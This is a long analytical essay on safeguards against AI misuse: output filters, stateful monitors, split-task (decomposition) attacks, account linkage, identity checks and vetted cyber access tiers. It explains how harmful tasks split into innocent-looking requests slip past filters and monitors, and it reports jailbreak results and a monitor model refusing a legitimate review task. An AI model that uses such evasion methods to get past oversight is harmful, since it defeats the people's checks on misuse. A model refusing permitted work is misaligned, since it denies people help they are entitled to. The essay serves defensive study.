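- The filter is outside the model. Its designers can study the model's answers during training, but the filter can't see the model's parameters or internal activity.
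- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of time to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel.

The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Under these assumptions, two prompts can differ in a way that takes more computation to detect than the filter can do.

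Cryptographers have good reason to believe the assumptions but haven't proved them. The time-lock puzzle in the main proof would fail if someone could factor large numbers quickly, as a powerful enough quantum computer could. Other puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with any time-lock puzzle. The related question of whether public-key encryption is secure is also an open mathematical problem, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026).

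A more serious objection is that Ball and colleagues prove only that at least one model has this weakness. They construct that model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They haven't shown that Claude or ChatGPT behaves the same way, so Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), overstates the result.

Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body that wants one filter for every company's models can't assume all the models are well behaved, so a single bad case is enough to defeat a general guarantee. They also point out that weaknesses that look artificial can turn out to matter. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

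The reply about outside bodies is convincing for a regulator without access to the models, but a company that filters its own model is in a better position because it needs a filter for only one model, whose parameters it can inspect. However, Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which another team used the gap in computing power to get past the filters on several commercial chatbots, including Google's Gemini. The gap is evidently a practical problem too, although the theorem doesn't prove that those chatbots had to be vulnerable.

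The theorem is also less informative about filters that are only moderately weaker than the model. For example, it doesn't cover a filter that does 1% of the model's computation, because that is many more than *t*^ε steps when *t* is large. Such a filter might still fail if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers suspect.

### More computation and a view inside the model

One response is to put more resources into filtering. Ball and colleagues doubt this makes sense, because a filter as powerful as the model would need safeguards of its own, and a company that trusted the filter could use it instead of the model. This argument seems hasty, because a company might train a second copy of its model only to judge requests, and the two copies could make different mistakes.

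To save money, Anthropic uses a cheap filter to select suspicious requests for an expensive filter to check. A harmful request that the cheap filter doesn't flag as suspicious never reaches the expensive one.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested filters with increasingly large computing budgets. The rate of harmful answers fell at first but levelled off above zero for every model and every type of filter. However, most of the filters used simple rules, and the researchers used a list of keywords to judge whether an answer was harmful. A harmless answer that contained words on the list could count as harmful, so part of the remaining rate may be measurement error.

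Reading the model's internal activity, as the probe in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers does, is a more promising response, because it draws on computation that a small outside filter can't perform. Ball and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this kind of filter, and they conclude that auditors should have access to models' internals.

This still doesn't give a guarantee. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model's internal activity towards safe answers, gives two reasons. Training examples are finite, and there are too many possible internal states and answers to check them all. An internal state that looks safe can also lead to unsafe text, because the model processes it further before choosing each word.

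Other researchers have tried to prove that a classifier is reliable over a whole range of inputs, which no series of test attacks could show. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examines three toxic-language classifiers trained for the study and built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The proofs instead confirmed that each classifier would class some areas of harmful content as safe. All three underlying models are much weaker than current ones, so commercial classifiers may do better.

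### Judging answers and actions

A filter can also check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues also prove that, for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it does more computation than the model. This result applies only to harm that would take the filter far too long to work out. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Where harm is easy to recognise, they say, an output filter is trivial to build. The theorem therefore matters more for advice with distant consequences than for answers that openly explain how to do something dangerous.

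When a model acts through software, the company can watch what it does as well as what it writes. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete the puzzle archive, but a monitor can wait for the delete command and block it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if it sees every action, can stop every action and has an exact list of the harmful ones. These conditions are realistic for some AI agents, such as one that works inside a company's database. They don't hold when the model explains chemistry to a person who will act on it later. A monitor may also fail if every action is ordinary but the contents of a file are harmful.

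An imperfect filter may still prevent most harm, because many people who want dangerous help will give up or lack the skill to get around it. Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers stop asking for systems that "never" produce some kind of harmful content. They prefer a rule that states an acceptable error rate, the kind of use it applies to and the kind of attacker the system must resist. They add that blocking too much can be dangerous, because a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy.

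### What the proofs rule out

The three arguments put different limits on what a company can promise:

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | A filter that judges programs of any length correctly by their behaviour | Perfect enforcement of simpler rules, and very low error rates in ordinary use |
| Leakage | A strict limit on what anyone can infer that costs nothing to honest users with closely related questions | Full help with unrelated questions, and defences that prevent much of the harm without a guarantee |
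| Computing power | A cheap outside filter that works for every possible model, if the cryptographic assumptions hold | Filters that do more computation, read the model's internal activity or suit one particular model |

Only the leakage argument deals directly with split tasks. Amer and colleagues exclude attacks that combine permitted answers from their analysis, and Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns prompts that lead to a harmful answer. A company could therefore solve the problems of undecidability and computing power and still allow every part of a split task. To catch the task, it would have to consider the answers together.

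## Monitors that judge a whole series of requests

A defence can catch a split task only if it keeps track of what the service has already given out. A stateful monitor identifies which earlier requests belong with the new one and keeps a record or summary of them. It then judges what all the answers would add up to, and blocks the next answer if it would complete something the service refuses to do.

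An attacker who has three of four necessary parts still can't finish the task, so the monitor can let some parts through. But because a company can't take back an answer, the monitor has to act before the model gives out the last part.

### A payroll system with a memory

In the payroll example, a colleague subtracted the total for nine people (470,000) from the total for all ten (520,000) to get Maria's salary. Suppose the system now records each total it gives the colleague and whose salaries that total includes. Before it releases another total, it checks whether the colleague could combine it with earlier ones to work out one person's salary. It releases the ten-person total but blocks the nine-person total, because the difference between them is Maria's salary.

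Comparing totals two at a time would not be enough. After getting the ten-person total, the colleague could ask for the total for Maria and four others (255,000), then for Maria and the remaining five (315,000). No two of these three groups differ by one person. But the two smaller groups together count everyone once and Maria twice, so

255,000 + 315,000 − 520,000 = 50,000

A monitor that checks all combinations would block the third total. A computer can do this check by solving linear equations. The check uses only who was in each group, not the amounts, so its refusals reveal nothing about anyone's pay.

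The monitor also blocks some honest requests. A manager who asks for the nine-person total while Maria is on leave can't get the department's total afterwards. The system must also identify which requests come from the same person. If, to be safe, it treated the whole staff as one person, one manager's request could block another's.

An AI service's monitor has no equations to solve, so it has to estimate what a set of answers would let someone do when combined. In their study of split programming tasks, Sun and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters whether small sets of requests completed a harmful task. Catching every complete set would have meant falsely flagging 48.3% of the other sets.

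### Reading a conversation as it grows

In the simplest design, a language model reads the whole conversation after each new message and checks whether the conversation is heading towards something harmful. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a "lightweight sequential monitor" of this kind in 2025, and later researchers have used it as a baseline, with very different results.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, reports one of the worst results for a sequential monitor. It tested its own version, which gave each turn a harm score and kept a running total. The monitor caught 12.11% of attacks and flagged 15.1% of harmless conversations, so flagging 15.1% of all conversations at random would have caught more attacks. Half the tests used a scorer that only looked for keywords. A running total also works only if the scores rise once an attack begins, and each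 turn of a split task can score as low as ordinary conversation. A monitor that judges the messages together doesn't depend on any single turn looking suspicious.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor also needs to see the model's answers, because the same question can get a vague reply or a detailed one. The paper's monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far, the new question and the model's answer to it, then either passes that answer to the user or blocks it.

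TurnGate aims to block at the first turn, *t\**, whose answer would give a capable person everything needed for the harmful goal. Blocking later is a failure. Blocking earlier carries a smaller penalty, since it cuts off a conversation that was not yet dangerous. In one version, the penalty for blocking at an earlier turn *t* is

*c* × (1 − *t*/*t\**)

where *c* is a constant. If the sixth answer would complete the task, blocking the third costs half of *c* and blocking the fifth costs a sixth.

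To train TurnGate, a small model with 4 billion parameters, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and computer security. The harmless ones used much of the same technical vocabulary, so that the monitor could not succeed by reacting to alarming words. They report that TurnGate detects hidden intent much better than earlier monitors, causes few needless refusals, and also works on subjects and attack methods outside its training.

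An automated evaluator decided which turn counted as *t\** in the training data, but an expert may need fewer answers than a novice, so the right moment to block depends on who is asking. Sun and colleagues also point out that a service must either make users wait while it checks the text or show them text that it can't take back if it later blocks the answer.

### Following one user across conversations

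A monitor that reads only one conversation at a time keeps no record of the user's earlier ones. Brown and colleagues, whose 2025 study tested decomposition attacks with 50 hard biology questions, also tested detectors that track a user across conversations. They measured these detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

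| Detector | Judging one request | Judging a user's most suspicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a standard safety classifier | 0.60 | – |
| The same classifier, trained on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The same training raised the classifier's score on conventional jailbreaks from 0.71 to 0.89, so split requests remained harder to recognise even when the defender had examples of them. Memory helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, probably because finding a pattern in thirty requests takes more reasoning than classifying one.

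In one way, the test was harder than monitoring ordinary traffic. Its "harmless" requests came from splitting up WMDP questions, which models readily answer, so the detectors had to tell two sets of biology questions apart. Most real users ask about other subjects.

The team first tried a rolling window, which showed the detector a user's latest requests, always fewer than 100. It worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful but failed when harmless ones pushed the harmful ones out of the window. Their better design scored every request for harm and kept the 30 highest-scoring ones in a buffer, however old they were. The buffer needs only one extra model call per request.

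Harmless requests could still take harmful ones' places in the buffer. Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, 20 of them harmful. If the scorer ranks a harmful request above a harmless one 76% of the time, a harmful request will, on average, rank below about 91 (24%) of the 380 harmless ones, and the buffer holds only 30 requests. Brown and colleagues found that diluting harmful requests with harmless ones still raised false positives significantly for every detector they tried.

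### What long histories do to a monitor

A monitor that reads everything doesn't have to choose what to keep, but language models become less reliable as the text gets longer. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed a coding agent's dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Periodic reminders in the text partly restored detection.

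Long histories can also make a monitor rate everyone as suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had Claude models review the records of an AI agent assigned to pay a user's debts. The models rated each record from 1 to 5 for suspicion. In some records the agent broke a rule, for example by making three payments of $3,100 when a single transfer of $9,500 was prohibited. Among short records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave clearly higher scores to those in which the agent broke a rule. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the average gap between the rule-breaking records and the others fell to about zero.

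The team then split the work into two steps. One model read the full record and listed the relevant facts in a ledger, without judging them. Another model saw only the ledger and gave the score. With Sonnet 4.5, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in the longest records.

When asked to look for split payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to review any record shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently because it misclassified the task as a request to help with money laundering. Keeping a neutral ledger also avoided these refusals, but the ledger was sometimes so neutral that the second model failed to detect anything wrong.

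Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each of four violations, specifying what kind of fact the first model should record. An AI company rarely knows in advance which harmful project a user might be assembling, and a fact that seems irrelevant at first may turn out to matter later.

### Searching everyone's requests

Some monitors look for related requests across all of a service's traffic. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service can't tell who sent each request. It converts each request into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar requests get similar lists. An ordinary embedding would not connect the parts of a split task, because their subjects can be quite different. For example, someone planning a surprise party might ask how many people fit in a village hall, where to buy balloons and how to keep a cake fresh overnight. One of TwinGate's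 two embedding models is therefore trained to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together.

The other embedding model compares the literal meaning of requests. If a new request nearly repeats an old one, TwinGate copies the earlier decision, so popular harmless questions don't look like a coordinated attack. Otherwise, it searches for an earlier request with a similar purpose and blocks the new one if the match is close enough. The first part of an attack usually gets through because there is no earlier request to match it with.

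The team built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, including parts of about 8,700 harmful goals, and tested TwinGate on goals it had not seen in training. It blocked at least one part of more than 76% of these goals and fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at the 2.65th request. Requiring three matching requests before a block would have cut the catch rate from 77% to 51%. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 9% against TwinGate, and at most 18% when it adapted to TwinGate.

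In the same study, a sequential monitor wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. The test mixed many users' requests together, so this result is weak evidence of how such a monitor works within one person's conversation.

TwinGate is also fast. On four graphics processors it handled over 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for filters built on larger language models. One processor could store about 6 million past requests, which is only 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second, so TwinGate merges similar old entries to save space. Even when an attacker spaced the parts of a task as far apart as possible, detection still worked well with enough memory for only a quarter of the traffic, but it got worse at 15%.

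The low false positive rate calls for some caution because the test left out many of the legitimate but alarming questions that are hardest to judge. The harmless requests came from general collections, and Sun, Li and colleagues had removed any that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. Sun and colleagues later tested an adapted TwinGate on harmless requests for the same functions that attackers needed. It blocked no attacks within the false positive limits they had set.

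*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting attacks spread across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, and software places the request in a cluster with similar ones from any account. If the request looks suspicious, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model acting as a more careful judge reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

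The team hid split-up hacking exercises among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. The ordinary monitor judged each conversation separately, and an attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
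| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, more sensitive | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same false positive rate, clustering caught about ten percentage points more attacks. It also caught them about 30% earlier, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests because the language model reviewed so few of them. But in a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, blocking 1.47% of the harmless ones means blocking about 400 conversations by mistake. Attacks on a real service are likely to be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and clustering's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

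Six testers with full knowledge of the system then spent two months attacking it. They found that related subtasks could end up in different clusters if their descriptions used different vocabulary, and that ambiguous old requests stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The team changed the design to address both problems. Clustering also caught conventional jailbreaks, since people developing one tend to try many variants, even when they switch accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Attackers whose accounts are unconnected pose a separate problem for any monitor.

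The designs compare as follows:

| Monitor | What it remembers | When it acts | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor | One conversation | After each message | Rereads the conversation every time |
| TurnGate | One conversation, including the answers | Before delivering each answer | A small model reads every answer |
| Per-user buffer | A user's 30 most suspicious requests | At each new request | One more model call |
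| Ledger | Facts extracted from a long record | After reviewing the record | Two model calls, one of them long |
| TwinGate | Embeddings of everyone's requests | Before the model answers | Two small models and a search |
| Clustering | Suspicious requests from all accounts, in groups | At each new request | A search, and rarely a language model |

### A common test

These results come from different attacks, traffic and definitions of success, so their catch rates can't be used to rank the designs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on a shared set of about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. The records included 582 split harmful tasks, 583 harmless ones, and versions of the harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in.

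They also checked whether each monitor raised its first flag on time, meaning from the agent's first harmful step until the agent carried out the overall goal. The table gives results for split tasks with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, as the monitor. Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless records.

| What the monitor judged | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag at the right time |
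|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, with the whole conversation as context | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extracts from the conversation, chosen in a separate step | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| The user's messages and tool results, using Chen and colleagues' basic prompt | 94.4% | 13.6% |

Memory clearly helped, but a monitor without it still flagged 78% of the harmful tasks, so many of those tasks must have contained a step that looked harmful by itself. In one example, the agent drafts an email to steal passwords long before it reaches its final goal. The benchmark is therefore easier for a monitor than a strict decomposition attack, in which a model would be right to answer each part by itself.

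Most of the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag still stops an attacker, so the monitor provides more security than its timing scores suggest. But early flags also suggest that the monitor reacts to sensitive subjects before anyone has done anything wrong, and honest users raise those subjects too. The timing scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold using the test data. Choosing it on separate data lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

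Extracting evidence before judging it gave the best timing, which fits what Yang and colleagues found with ledgers. Looking at the agent's actions also protected against prompt injection, a different danger in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. On these attacks, the monitor that judged the whole conversation scored an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the one that judged the latest action scored 0.985.

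A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for blocking users automatically, because stopping one harmless conversation in ten would make a service unpleasant to use. By comparison, Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. The 10% rate might be tolerable if a flag only led to another automated check. The evidence is also limited because a single Gemma model wrote all the agents' conversations and the main results do not include attackers who adapt to the monitor.

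Monitoring is more expensive if the monitor rereads the whole conversation after every message. Over a 70-message conversation, it reads 70 × 71/2, or 2,485, messages in total, about 35 times as many as if it read each message once. Storing intermediate results can save much of this work, but the cost still rises with the length of the conversation.

### Innocent projects that look like attacks

The longer the history of requests a monitor covers, the more innocent work it can mistake for an attack. Over months of work, a security consultant or a crime novelist could collect every part of something the model would refuse to provide whole, like the student who asks all of an attacker's questions for innocent reasons. A monitor that judges only what the answers add up to would have to block these users, just as the payroll monitor blocked the manager.

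Pramod and colleagues tested for a related mistake. They changed the endings of harmful records so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these records, although the agent had done nothing harmful. A service that acted on such flags would interrupt people, or send their conversations to human reviewers, after the model had already refused.

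A milder response does less damage to honest users who are flagged by mistake. The 2025 design by Brown and colleagues refuses all of a flagged user's later requests. TurnGate ends only the current conversation when it blocks an answer, and Shen and colleagues say a service could adapt it to let the conversation continue. Withholding a single answer seems the best response when the only evidence is a series of ordinary questions, since an honest user loses much less.

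### The privacy cost of remembering

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and the designs differ in how much data they need to keep. A sequential monitor can delete everything when the conversation ends. A per-user buffer stores only a few requests, but they are the ones that look most alarming, and they may be the ones a person would least want an employee, a court or a thief to read.

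TwinGate needs no names or account details, and stores embeddings instead of text. But it keeps a trace of everyone's requests, and an embedding still carries information about what the person asked. Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such data indefinitely would violate privacy principles. Clustering raises another concern, because the language model that judges one user's request may also read parts of other people's conversations.

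Deleting records sooner protects users but gives patient attackers an advantage. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable data, for example, would not cover a project spread over a year. The payroll system can safely delete its list once salaries have changed, because the old totals no longer reveal anyone's current pay. But a correct explanation of chemistry may stay useful for decades, so there is no similar point when an AI company can delete its record of an answer without losing some protection.

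## When requests cannot be traced to one person

A monitor that assesses answers together has to know which answers went to the same person or group, an ability called linkage. The payroll system could protect Maria's salary because one colleague asked for both totals. Suppose instead that one person asks for the total pay of all ten people, and someone else, using a different account, asks for the total for the nine people other than Maria. Neither total reveals her salary by itself, but if the two people share their answers, they can subtract one from the other to find it.

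Sun and colleagues proved limits on what even an ideal defender can achieve when the service can't tell who will combine the answers.

### Two situations with the same log

Sun and colleagues distinguish a *linkable group* from an *access coalition*. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they came from one account. An access coalition is the person or group that ends up with a set of answers. The two may not match, because one coalition may use several accounts that the service can't connect, and many unrelated people may share one account, as when a company's whole staff uses it.

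The payroll log shows two accounts and two totals. The accounts may belong to two managers who are preparing separate budgets and never speak to each other, or to two people who plan to work out Maria's salary by subtracting one total from the other. The log would be identical in both cases, so any rule the system follows would treat them the same way. Releasing both totals would reveal Maria's salary to the people working together, but withholding one may mean refusing an honest manager.

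Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for any monitor that relies on the service's own record of requests, however much computing power it has. Reading the model's draft answers or internal activity doesn't help the service tell the two situations apart, because the model computes both from the requests, so they would be the same in either situation. The service needs information from somewhere else.

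### The best result from a single attempt

A service that can't identify the attacker can still block some requests, but it will also refuse honest users. Sun and colleagues calculate the exact trade-off for an ideal defender that remembers every request, knows which requests the service can link, and knows which part of which harmful task each answer would supply. The attacker follows a fixed plan and asks for each part once. Legitimate users ask for the same parts, and nothing in the log distinguishes their requests from the attacker's.

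Under these conditions, the lowest attack success rate the defender can guarantee for every task is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

*B* is the average number of legitimate requests for these parts that the defender is prepared to block. *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Each task has a part with the fewest legitimate requests, and *D* is the sum of those numbers across all tasks. The "max" only stops the result from falling below zero.

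The formula holds because an attacker needs every part of a task, so the defender can stop the task by blocking just one. The attacker's request looks like all the others, so the defender has to block every request for that part to be sure of stopping it. It therefore does best to choose the part that the fewest honest people want. If its budget is too small to block all those requests, it can do no better than to block the chosen part of every task with probability *B*/*D* and otherwise block nothing.

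In the simplest case that Sun and colleagues worked out, there are 91 tasks with 365 parts in total, and each part has one matching legitimate request. The cheapest part of every task therefore has one legitimate request, so *D* is 91. If the defender will block 1% of the 365 legitimate requests, *B* is 3.65 and the attack success rate is

1 − 3.65/91 ≈ 0.96

The attacker still succeeds about 96% of the time. To bring that rate to zero, the defender must block 91 of the 365 legitimate requests, or about 25%.

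The team's full dataset has 11,393 legitimate requests, with between 10 and 53 for each part. If the defender blocks the parts with the fewest legitimate requests, stopping every task means refusing 17.5% of legitimate requests instead of 25%. If the defender can refuse only 1%, the formula still gives attackers a success rate of about 94%. Stopping every task requires fewer refusals when several tasks need the same part, since blocking that part can disrupt them all. When the researchers merged 80% of the parts across tasks, the share of legitimate requests refused fell to 13.4%.

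### Why regular users make defence easier

These figures are based on the assumption that honest users look as unfamiliar as attackers. Suppose the same finance officer has asked the payroll system for the nine-person total every month for two years. The system could keep answering her and refuse the first request for that total from any unfamiliar account.

Sun and colleagues tested this idea with the ideal defender. When the legitimate requests for each part came from a stable, recognisable group, the defender stopped every attack while blocking only about 0.8% of legitimate requests. When every legitimate user appeared to be new, it had to block 17.5% of them to achieve the same protection. The requests and the harmful tasks were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from being able to recognise regular users.

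Real services probably fall between these extremes. The team tried 800 random ways of sorting legitimate requests into recognisable groups. With 1% of legitimate requests refused, the median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the results lay between about 36% and 91%. Recognising some legitimate requests helps, but how much depends on how regularly honest users return for the same kind of help. The honest users who are refused are mainly newcomers, such as a student starting a first security project.

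Repeated attempts weaken even the ideal defence. Each attempt gives the attacker another chance, but the service never finds out whether a block stopped an attacker or an ordinary user, so it can't learn from its mistakes as the attacker can. The service can withstand repeated attempts by refusing everyone some part that the harmful task requires, but this also blocks people with legitimate uses for that part. Otherwise, it needs new information or some way to make further attempts take more money or effort.

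### Ten policies on programming tasks

The mathematics doesn't show how close practical monitors come to the ideal, so the researchers built a test. Of the 262 programming tasks that had met their conditions for a decomposition attack, they used the 91 for which every part had at least ten verified legitimate requests. They also included 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from a public collection of chatbot conversations, to measure how often a defence would block people with unrelated questions.

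In a careless test, a defence could succeed by recognising how the attacker's requests were written. To prevent this, the researchers kept the traffic the same but changed which request for each part counted as the attacker's from run to run, so the same wording was an attack in one run and an honest question in another.

The ten policies included a baseline with no defence, two filters that read only the current request, and adapted versions of several monitors from the previous section. One privileged policy received the exact list of which request supplied which part. To count as usable, a policy could block at most 1% of the matching legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives results for tasks not used to train the defences or set their thresholds. Its last row adds a reference case in which the defender can see who collects the answers.

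| Policy | Attack success | Matching legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Filter based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Language model that also sees descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
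| Ledger of neutral facts, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Matching each request to a list of known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact knowledge of every part, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Reference: knowledge of who collects the answers | 0% | 0% |

Within the limits, only the sequential monitor stopped any attacks, and it stopped fewer than 3%. On a separate set of 23 tasks of kinds new to the defences, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed. Outside the limits, the sequential monitor let through only 2.5% of attacks on these tasks, but it blocked 65% of the matching legitimate requests.

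The last two rows are the most informative. With exact knowledge of what every request supplied, the policy stopped all the attacks but also refused more than a fifth of the honest users who wanted the same help. When it kept a separate record for each identity, it refused no honest users but stopped none of the attacks that came through unconnected identities. A defender who also knew where the answers went could stop every attack without affecting anyone else.

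The results for the practical monitors are weaker evidence. Four of them relied on a language model with only 2 billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the legitimate requests opened with a long block of background text, so these monitors seldom reached the question. TwinGate originally read less than 5% of each request, although a corrected version still blocked nothing within the limits. Better monitors would probably recognise dangerous combinations more often, but they would still have the same drawback as the exact policy, which had it despite making no recognition errors.

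### How far the result carries over

All the tasks were synthetic programming exercises, and the guarded service was a DeepSeek model as it stood in July 2026. Sun and colleagues say the results show how the problem works but don't measure how common it is. They had no data on how often real people share answers, how well companies link accounts, or what a new identity costs.

The assumption that attackers are indistinguishable from honest users is the one most likely to fail in practice. In the theorem's model, a service can use account details, timing and network routing to link requests, but a careful attacker leaves no useful trace in any of them. Payment records, which lie outside the model, might still connect the accounts. Real attackers also make mistakes. OpenAI connected several ChatGPT accounts to criminal groups through posts in a Telegram channel, which the theorem doesn't cover.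 But investigators may find such evidence only after the AI model has given its answers, and the theorem concerns attacks that the service must stop in time.

The theorem also assumes that an attacker can always get a new identity. This may be easy for someone who needs three answers, but an operation that needs thousands would have to spend time or money on each identity, and each one would add to the chance of leaving a trace.

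How much these refusals matter also depends on whether they are measured against all legitimate traffic or only against legitimate requests for parts of a protected task. In one of the team's traffic mixes, only 0.061% of legitimate requests asked for any such part. Blocking a quarter of those would affect about 0.016% of all legitimate traffic, less than the 0.05% that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged. Sun and colleagues object that measuring against all traffic understates the burden on legitimate users. Their objection is fair for computer security, where the refusals would fall on one profession whose work protects everyone else. For a weapons topic where a necessary part has almost no honest users, a company could reasonably refuse that part to everyone, and the theorem puts the burden on legitimate users near zero in that case.

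### Checking who users are

If a company checked every user's identity and allowed each person one account, a single attacker could not easily pose as several users, and a monitor could follow that person's whole history. To open more accounts, the attacker would need other people's help or documents, which are harder to get than a new email address.

Identity checks don't show who else will see an answer. Two verified colleagues can compare payroll totals as easily as two anonymous ones, and the log would look the same whether or not they did. The checks should therefore work better against a person acting alone than against an organised group, such as the state-sponsored one behind the 2025 espionage campaign.

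The company that makes the model may also have no direct contact with the person using it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who reach Claude through cloud providers, resellers and other companies' products. One business customer's account could carry requests from thousands of people, and a monitor that treated those requests as one person's might flag an attack where there was none. To avoid this, the business would have to check its own users and give Anthropic at least a stable code for each one.

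Identity checks pose a considerable privacy risk. People ask chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and a company that holds both identity documents and conversations could expose both in one breach. The checks also exclude people without accepted documents and delay everyone else at sign-up, although most of these people would never have asked for anything dangerous.

Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible remedy. A trusted body checks a person once and issues a digital token, which the person can use to prove to a service that they are a real person with only one account, without giving their name. The service must still link all the requests made with that token so that the monitor can assess them together, and a long enough history might reveal who the person is.

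### Vetted access

A company can instead ask for detailed proof only from people who need risky help, while everyone else uses the model with strict safeguards. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Anthropic's use of this approach. Its generally available models block most cyber work, but approved security professionals get fewer blocks.

Vetting works the same way as recognising regular users. In the balanced example, stopping every attack meant blocking 91 legitimate requests. If vetted users had sent 90% of those requests, the service could answer them and refuse the chosen parts to everyone else. It would then block about nine legitimate requests, or 2.5% of the 365, instead of 25%. Repeated attempts wouldn't help an outsider, because the service would refuse those parts every time. This assumes that the service recognises every relevant request and that no vetted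 user passes answers to an attacker.

Only a handful of organisations had access to the first Mythos model in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By early June the group had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, as eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported. In October, Anthropic merged its two access programmes into one with three tiers, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, describes:

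| Tier | Permitted work | Who may qualify | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Internal and government test teams, security testing firms | Up to a few weeks |
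| Specialized Access | Tests of high-risk systems, such as power grids and flight systems | A limited group of organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | – |

The lowest tier still has strict limits. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that require a multistage cyber operation. Under the ordinary safeguards, the service blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, it blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. A dishonest member of that tier would gain something, but far less than from the unguarded model. Members whose legitimate work resembles an attack would need a higher tier.

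Pogorelec reports that individual researchers can't currently join the Red Team tier, even though people working alone find and report many software flaws. Organisations that qualify for that tier get Defense Access while they wait, which makes the delay less harmful. The US government's role in the highest tier could be a larger obstacle for foreign operators of power grids or telephone networks, whose systems need testing as much as American ones. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for the US public sector, which gives American public bodies another route to access.

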